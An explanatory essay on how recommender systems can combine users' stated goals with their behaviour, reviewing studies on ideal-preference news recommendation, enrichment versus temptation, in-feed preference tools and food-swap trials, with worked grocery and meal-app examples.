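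Partial awareness causes a similar problem in the cooking app. Suppose the user underestimates how long the clips will hold their attention and expects a reward of 4.5 from each clip instead of 4. The horizon they believe they need rises from 5 recommendations to 10 without the button, and from 3.5 to 6.5 with it. If they expected at least as much from clips as from lessons, they would see no reason to steer the app.

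Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems with social media. The same may be true of the grocery customers who changed their orders and then declined commitment. A learner that waits for people to take precautions may therefore help those who already manage their temptations and overlook others who need more help. Someone who leaves biscuits in the cart every week may be happy to eat them, or may wrongly expect each packet to last until the next delivery.

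## Asking users what they want to change

An app that can't tell whether a customer is happy with their weekly biscuits could ask. Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, urged developers of recommenders to ask users what they want at a time when most relied on clicks and purchases. They accepted that behavioral data is easy to collect and good at predicting more behavior. But they pointed out that Netflix's key measure, whether people watch, can't show whether someone gets value from the service or is addicted to it.

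When people say one thing and do another, Ekstrand and Willemsen see two possible explanations. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case the recommender should follow their behavior. Or the user may be unhappy with their behavior and want to change it, for example by eating more healthily, in which case recommendations based on that behavior will reinforce it.

The paper also suggests adapting recommendations to how far along the person is in making a change. Someone who hasn't considered changing may need information, and someone preparing to change may need a plan. Someone who has already changed needs recommendations that don't tempt them back. The paper offers arguments rather than data, but researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

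### Recommending what people ideally want

The largest test used news articles. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023), Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people about 52 social media posts that linked to articles. For each article, people said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later, and how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read it. The researchers then trained a program to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from their read-now and save-for-later answers about the other 42.

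In the main experiment, which the researchers preregistered, 6,488 new people answered the same questions about the 42 articles. Each then got one recommendation from the remaining ten, which was either the article the program predicted they would actually want most, the one it predicted they would ideally want most, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations would have differed.

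| Outcome | Fitted to actual preference | Fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
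| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People clicked less on the ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but felt better off by about 0.37 standard deviations, judging from the published test statistics. Willingness to pay and to return, which matter most to a company, rose by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had turned it down. This made the two groups comparable, but on a real platform people would skip many of the articles they ideally want to read. If a score of 1 means no benefit, and people who turn an article down get nothing from it, the average benefit is 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for actual recommendations and 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for ideal ones. The advantage of ideal recommendations then almost disappears. This calculation is crude because people who skip one article usually read something else.

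The experiment also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether people would keep returning or come to resent attempts to improve them. The "actual" preferences were survey answers too, so the experiment compared two kinds of statement rather than statements with past behavior. The researchers had picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much. An ordinary feed would probably produce smaller effects.

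### Separating enrichment from temptation

An ideal recommendation helps only if the user takes it. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, build this into a model in which every item has two values for a user. Its enrichment, *u*, is its long-term benefit, and its temptation, *v*, is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score,

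λu + (1 − λ)v

where λ is the weight on enrichment. When users rate something afterward, their feedback follows the same formula with a different λ. The model assumes that this second weight is at least as large as the first, because rating something takes more reflection than choosing it.

The user can also turn down the recommendation and choose an outside option, such as another website or a takeaway. Suppose a meal app can suggest one dinner to someone whose λ is 0.25 when choosing and 0.75 when rating.

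| Dinner | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Feedback score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil stew (app) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Homemade pizza (app) | 5 | 6 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Takeaway burger (outside) | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| Leftovers (outside) | 6 | 1 | 2.25 | 4.75 |

The stew is the most enriching dinner, but the user won't eat it if a burger or leftovers are available. When the alternative is a burger, the user eats the burger and gets 1 if the app suggests stew, but eats pizza and gets 5 if it suggests pizza. When the alternative is leftovers, suggesting stew is better, because the user eats the leftovers and gets 6. If the app doesn't know which alternative the user has, it should suggest pizza whenever the chance of a burger is above 20%.

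Anwar and colleagues prove that picking the best suggestion for each occasion in this way is also the best long-run strategy, provided the app knows everything except which outside option the user has that day. They point out that, unlike in standard models, an extra suggestion can do harm. For example, adding a tempting cake to the list could lead the user to choose it over a better dinner.

The app can't observe enrichment and temptation directly, but ratings and choices mix them in different proportions. If the app knows both weights, and R and C are the feedback and choice scores, then in this example

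u = 1.5R − 0.5C

For the stew this gives 9 − 1 = 8, and for the pizza 7.875 − 2.875 = 5, as in the table. If enrichment had the same weight in ratings as in choices, no calculation could separate the two values.

In practice, the app also has to estimate the weights, using patterns across many users and items. The method searches for values that minimize α times the error in predicting ratings plus β times the error in explaining choices, where α + β = 1. A choice counts as an error when an item the user passed over has a higher estimated score than the one they picked. α and β control how closely the model fits the ratings and choices. The λ for feedback determines how strongly the app treats ratings as evidence of enrichment.

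In simulations of 1,000 users, the method did better than four simpler recommenders. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the outside options, recommending by clicks enriched users more than recommending by ratings, because it kept them from turning to those options. A meal app that suggested only the most wholesome dinners could similarly drive users to less wholesome food elsewhere.

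For a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues used MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. The data don't include which films were recommended to people, so the researchers simulated this from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that temptation doesn't affect ratings, fitted their model, and treated the fitted values as the truth while simulating 50 rounds of viewing. Their method produced more enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks. This result was almost certain, because the simulation followed the method's assumptions and gave it perfect information. The simulation illustrates the strategy but provides little evidence about how real viewers would fare.

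### Questions inside the feed

Ratings come after consumption and concern one item at a time. Users could instead describe what they want more or less of, but they rarely open a settings page to do so. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects these preferences within the feed of YouTube Shorts, a stream of short videos. Users write down topics they want to "See More" of or "Avoid". When the extension can't determine whether a video fits one of these topics, it prompts the user to clarify. It also suggests new topics, for example after someone dislikes a video, and periodically summarizes what the person has been watching.

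YouTube's recommender learns from behavior, so Compass has to turn the user's statements into behavior. If fewer than 6% of the videos over the past 48 hours match a wanted topic, Compass searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos that match an "Avoid" topic before the user sees them.

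In a ten-day field study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without questions in the feed, where they had to visit a separate page to change their preferences. Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other group made one refinement in total, an average of 0.14 per person. Videos matching "See More" topics made up 49.3% of Compass users' feeds and 20.3% of the others'. Compass users also spent a much larger share of their viewing time on those videos.

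Compass differed from the other version in two ways. It asked questions, and it also monitored the feed and corrected it automatically, running about 21 background simulations per person compared with 6 in the other group. The automatic corrections may explain most of the difference in what people saw. The groups did not differ significantly on "Avoid" topics, probably because both versions filtered those videos out.

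Barua and colleagues measured how well feeds matched what people had asked for, not whether people were better off. Compass users gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the study had only 15 participants, recruited through personal contacts and word of mouth, so this could be due to chance. The refinement result is more convincing because the difference is so large. One person in the comparison group forgot the system existed. Much the same could happen with a grocery app that asks about goals only when a customer signs up.

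### What people can't or won't say

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, criticize the reliance on behavior but don't think users' statements should replace it, because people often can't explain their preferences. Someone can tell at a glance that the nachos look better than the salad without knowing how they reached that judgment. Morewedge and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two kinds of data and studying where they diverge.

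This objection matters less when an app asks people for goals than when it asks for explanations. An app can stop suggesting biscuits on weekdays without knowing why a customer buys them, so it can ask about the suggestion rather than the reasons. The objection matters more when the app asks for general rules, because a customer who asks for "healthy dinners" may dislike most dinners that fit the description. Ekstrand and Willemsen note that people who can't say what they want can still respond to ideas, and Compass takes this approach when it asks about a particular video.

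People may also give the answer that sounds best. If they under-report cakes and biscuits in their diaries, they may well overstate their wish to give them up. Suppose 30% of an app's customers want to eat fewer biscuits. When the app asks, 90% of them say so, but so do 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 customers, 410 would say yes, and 270 of those would mean it. A yes would be useful evidence, since it would raise the probability that a customer wants to cut down from 30% to about 66%, but an app that took every yes at face value would be wrong about a third of the people who said it.

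Researchers have tried to make people less likely to give the respectable answer automatically. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24. In a survey, participants spent a minute scrolling through eight news posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to what they wanted in their ideal feed, so they couldn't ask for more of everything. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

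The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out the four people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap loosely, counting anyone who engaged with a low-quality post after giving that type of content one coin or none. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so someone with almost no preference could qualify by clicking on one low-quality post.

In interviews, participants then designed a news feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or an activist. Kim and colleagues chose this approach so that people wouldn't have to defend their own habits. Participants mostly favored balanced and trustworthy posts, and their feeds were less similar to a feed ranked by engagement than random feeds were. But we can't conclude from what people choose for someone else that they want the same for themselves. Two participants also approached the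 task as a company would and chose posts to keep people on the site.

Some participants also doubted that people have settled preferences to report. One thought many users "don't have a strong preference", and another said people might feel liberal on some days and not on others. Such people will still answer a survey. Asking again later helps identify them, because an answer made up on the spot is more likely to change. But asking again doesn't identify someone who gives the same respectable answer every time, so the app also needs to look at what people do.

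### Combining a stated goal with purchase history

Suppose the person who takes a pastry 73 times in 100 tells a meal-planning app that they would like to have one only 25 times in 100. The app could convert both figures into utilities and average them. The purchases put the pastry ahead of the fruit by about 1, and the stated goal puts it behind by about 1.1. If the goal gets a weight of *w*, the pastry's lead is

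1 − 2.1w

Fruit comes first only if *w* is above about 0.48. With equal weights, the app would plan pastries 49% of the time, which matches neither the person's behavior nor their request.

Letting the amount of data set the weights would be worse. Suppose the app counts the goal as 50 observed choices. It would put the pastry's share at 57% after 100 real choices and at 71% after 1,000. The goal would lose its influence only because people eat more often than they answer questions.

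A better approach is to use the goal to decide how often the app suggests pastries, and the purchase history to estimate what the goal leaves open, such as which fruit the person likes, what they can afford and which substitutes they are likely to accept. Suppose the person wants less sugar and would accept yogurt half the time, for an improvement of 2 units each time, or an apple 15% of the time, for an improvement of 4. Yogurt is the better suggestion, because its expected improvement is 1 unit and the apple's is 0.6.

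Under this arrangement, the goal fully controls suggestions of the food it names, but it doesn't affect suggestions of other foods or limit what the person may buy. Someone who wants a pastry can still search for one. The third of customers who said yes without meaning it therefore lose only a convenient suggestion. Stronger measures, such as hiding pastries from search results, should require a specific request that the person confirms later.

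The app can also use purchases to decide when to ask again. In the earlier example of prefilled carts, each order in which a customer left the biscuits in lowered by about 18% the odds that they wanted to cut down. The stated goal raised those odds by a factor of 4.5, so eight such orders would cancel it out. An app that only updated its estimate would therefore drop the goal after about two months of weekly orders, without telling the customer. But someone struggling to change would also keep buying biscuits, so the app should ask whether the goal still stands. It might also ask after a sudden change in shopping, which could mean a new diet, a new medicine or a new household member.

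The app should ask when the person is calm and fed, as in the earlier test for a habit the user wants to change. It could ask between orders, with a question that makes either answer easy, such as "Do you still want fewer biscuits on weekdays, or has that changed?" Compass lets users set how often it interrupts them, and a grocery app could do the same.

Withdrawing a goal should be as easy as setting one. The app could show the goal wherever it affects a suggestion, with options to "add biscuits this time" or "drop this goal". Without the first option, a person who wanted biscuits for visitors would have to give up the goal to get them. Dropping the goal should take effect immediately, unless the person had asked in advance for a waiting period.

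The app should also record which suggestions the goal affected. If it stopped suggesting biscuits for three months, a fall in biscuit purchases then is poor evidence that the customer likes them less. The app should account for this when the goal ends. Otherwise the goal would continue to influence suggestions after the customer had withdrawn it.

### Whether purchases or eating change

*Yum-me*, an early food recommender (Yang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2017), divided the work this way. Users first stated their dietary restrictions and nutritional goals, such as eating fewer calories or more protein. The program removed meals that didn't fit, then learned each user's tastes from a quiz that had them compare photographs of food. In a study with 60 people, users accepted 42.63% more of its recommendations than of those from a system that relied on a survey alone. Taste data therefore helped the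 program recommend more appealing meals that still fit people's goals, but the study didn't measure what anyone ate.

More recently, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how suggestions aimed at health in general affect purchases. In *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, they had 1,201 American adults shop three times in a realistic simulated online store. On the second and third visits, some participants saw a nutrition grade from A to F on every product, and the store offered healthier alternatives when they tried to add one graded C or lower. This group accepted 27% of the suggested swaps, and the healthfulness of their baskets rose by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale relative to the control group.

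The swaps can't have caused much of that rise. The store offered each person 2.3 swaps on a typical visit, so people accepted about 0.6 per basket of 11 items. Each accepted swap would have had to improve a product by around 86 points to produce the whole rise. Most of the rise probably came from the grades, though Grummon and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate their effects from those of the swaps.

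The store didn't ask what people wanted to change, and the effect was no larger among more health-conscious people. Shoppers who saw the grades and swaps also reported slightly more guilt, shame and worry, although 85% approved of stores offering health swaps. It's still unclear whether swaps that fit a person's own goals would work better or feel less like criticism. Nobody received the groceries, so the trial didn't measure what people ate.

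The trial that came closest to combining a goal with purchase history found no clear benefit. *Evaluation of an intervention to provide brief support and personalized feedback* (Piernas, Aveyard and colleagues, 2020) studied 113 English patients with raised cholesterol who had all said they were willing to change their diets. One group got a ten-minute consultation about saturated fat. A second group got the consultation and monthly reports, based on their loyalty card data, that listed their five main sources of saturated fat and suggested swaps. A control group got neither.

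| Change after three months, in percentage points of energy | Control | Consultation | Consultation and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated fat eaten (self-reported) | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Saturated fat purchased | −0.5 | −1.3 | −1.5 |

None of the differences from the control group was statistically significant, and the reports seem to have added little to the consultation. But the control group had only 17 people, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 3 points. The 95% range for the effect of the consultation and reports on saturated fat intake runs from a reduction of 1.9 points to an increase of 1.7, so a useful effect is still possible. The patients had also agreed to a target the researchers chose, rather than naming a habit they themselves wanted to change.

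Financial incentives may work better than information. In *Effect of Personalized Incentives on Dietary Quality of Groceries Purchased*, Vadiveloo, Guan and colleagues (2021) used customer data to give 209 adults personalized incentives to buy healthy foods. The dietary quality of their purchases improved by a small but significant amount. This suggests that purchase histories can help change what people buy, although the incentives may have worked mainly by making healthy food cheaper.

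Studies of eating usually have to rely on what people report. In *Impacts of consumption tracking and tailored feedback on meeting nutritional recommendations*, caregivers recorded what they and their children ate and received tailored advice. Afterward, the children were at least 23 percentage points more likely to meet a minimum standard for dietary variety. But the caregivers may have changed what they reported instead of what the family ate. A system that asks people for a goal and then asks whether they have met it would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because people would know which answer fit their goal.

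Purchase records would provide a check that doesn't depend on people's reports. *A Pilot Randomized Controlled Trial of a Digital Intervention* describes a suitable schedule. British loyalty-card holders could see feedback on the ready meals and pizzas they had bought and set their own goals for change. The researchers collected records of participants' loyalty-card purchases for six months before the program, during its six weeks, and for twelve weeks afterward. The final period would help distinguish a lasting change from one that depends on continued prompting. Researchers could use the same schedule to compare a goal-based recommender with an otherwise identical one that learns only from purchases, and ask participants at the end whether they still want what they asked for at the start.
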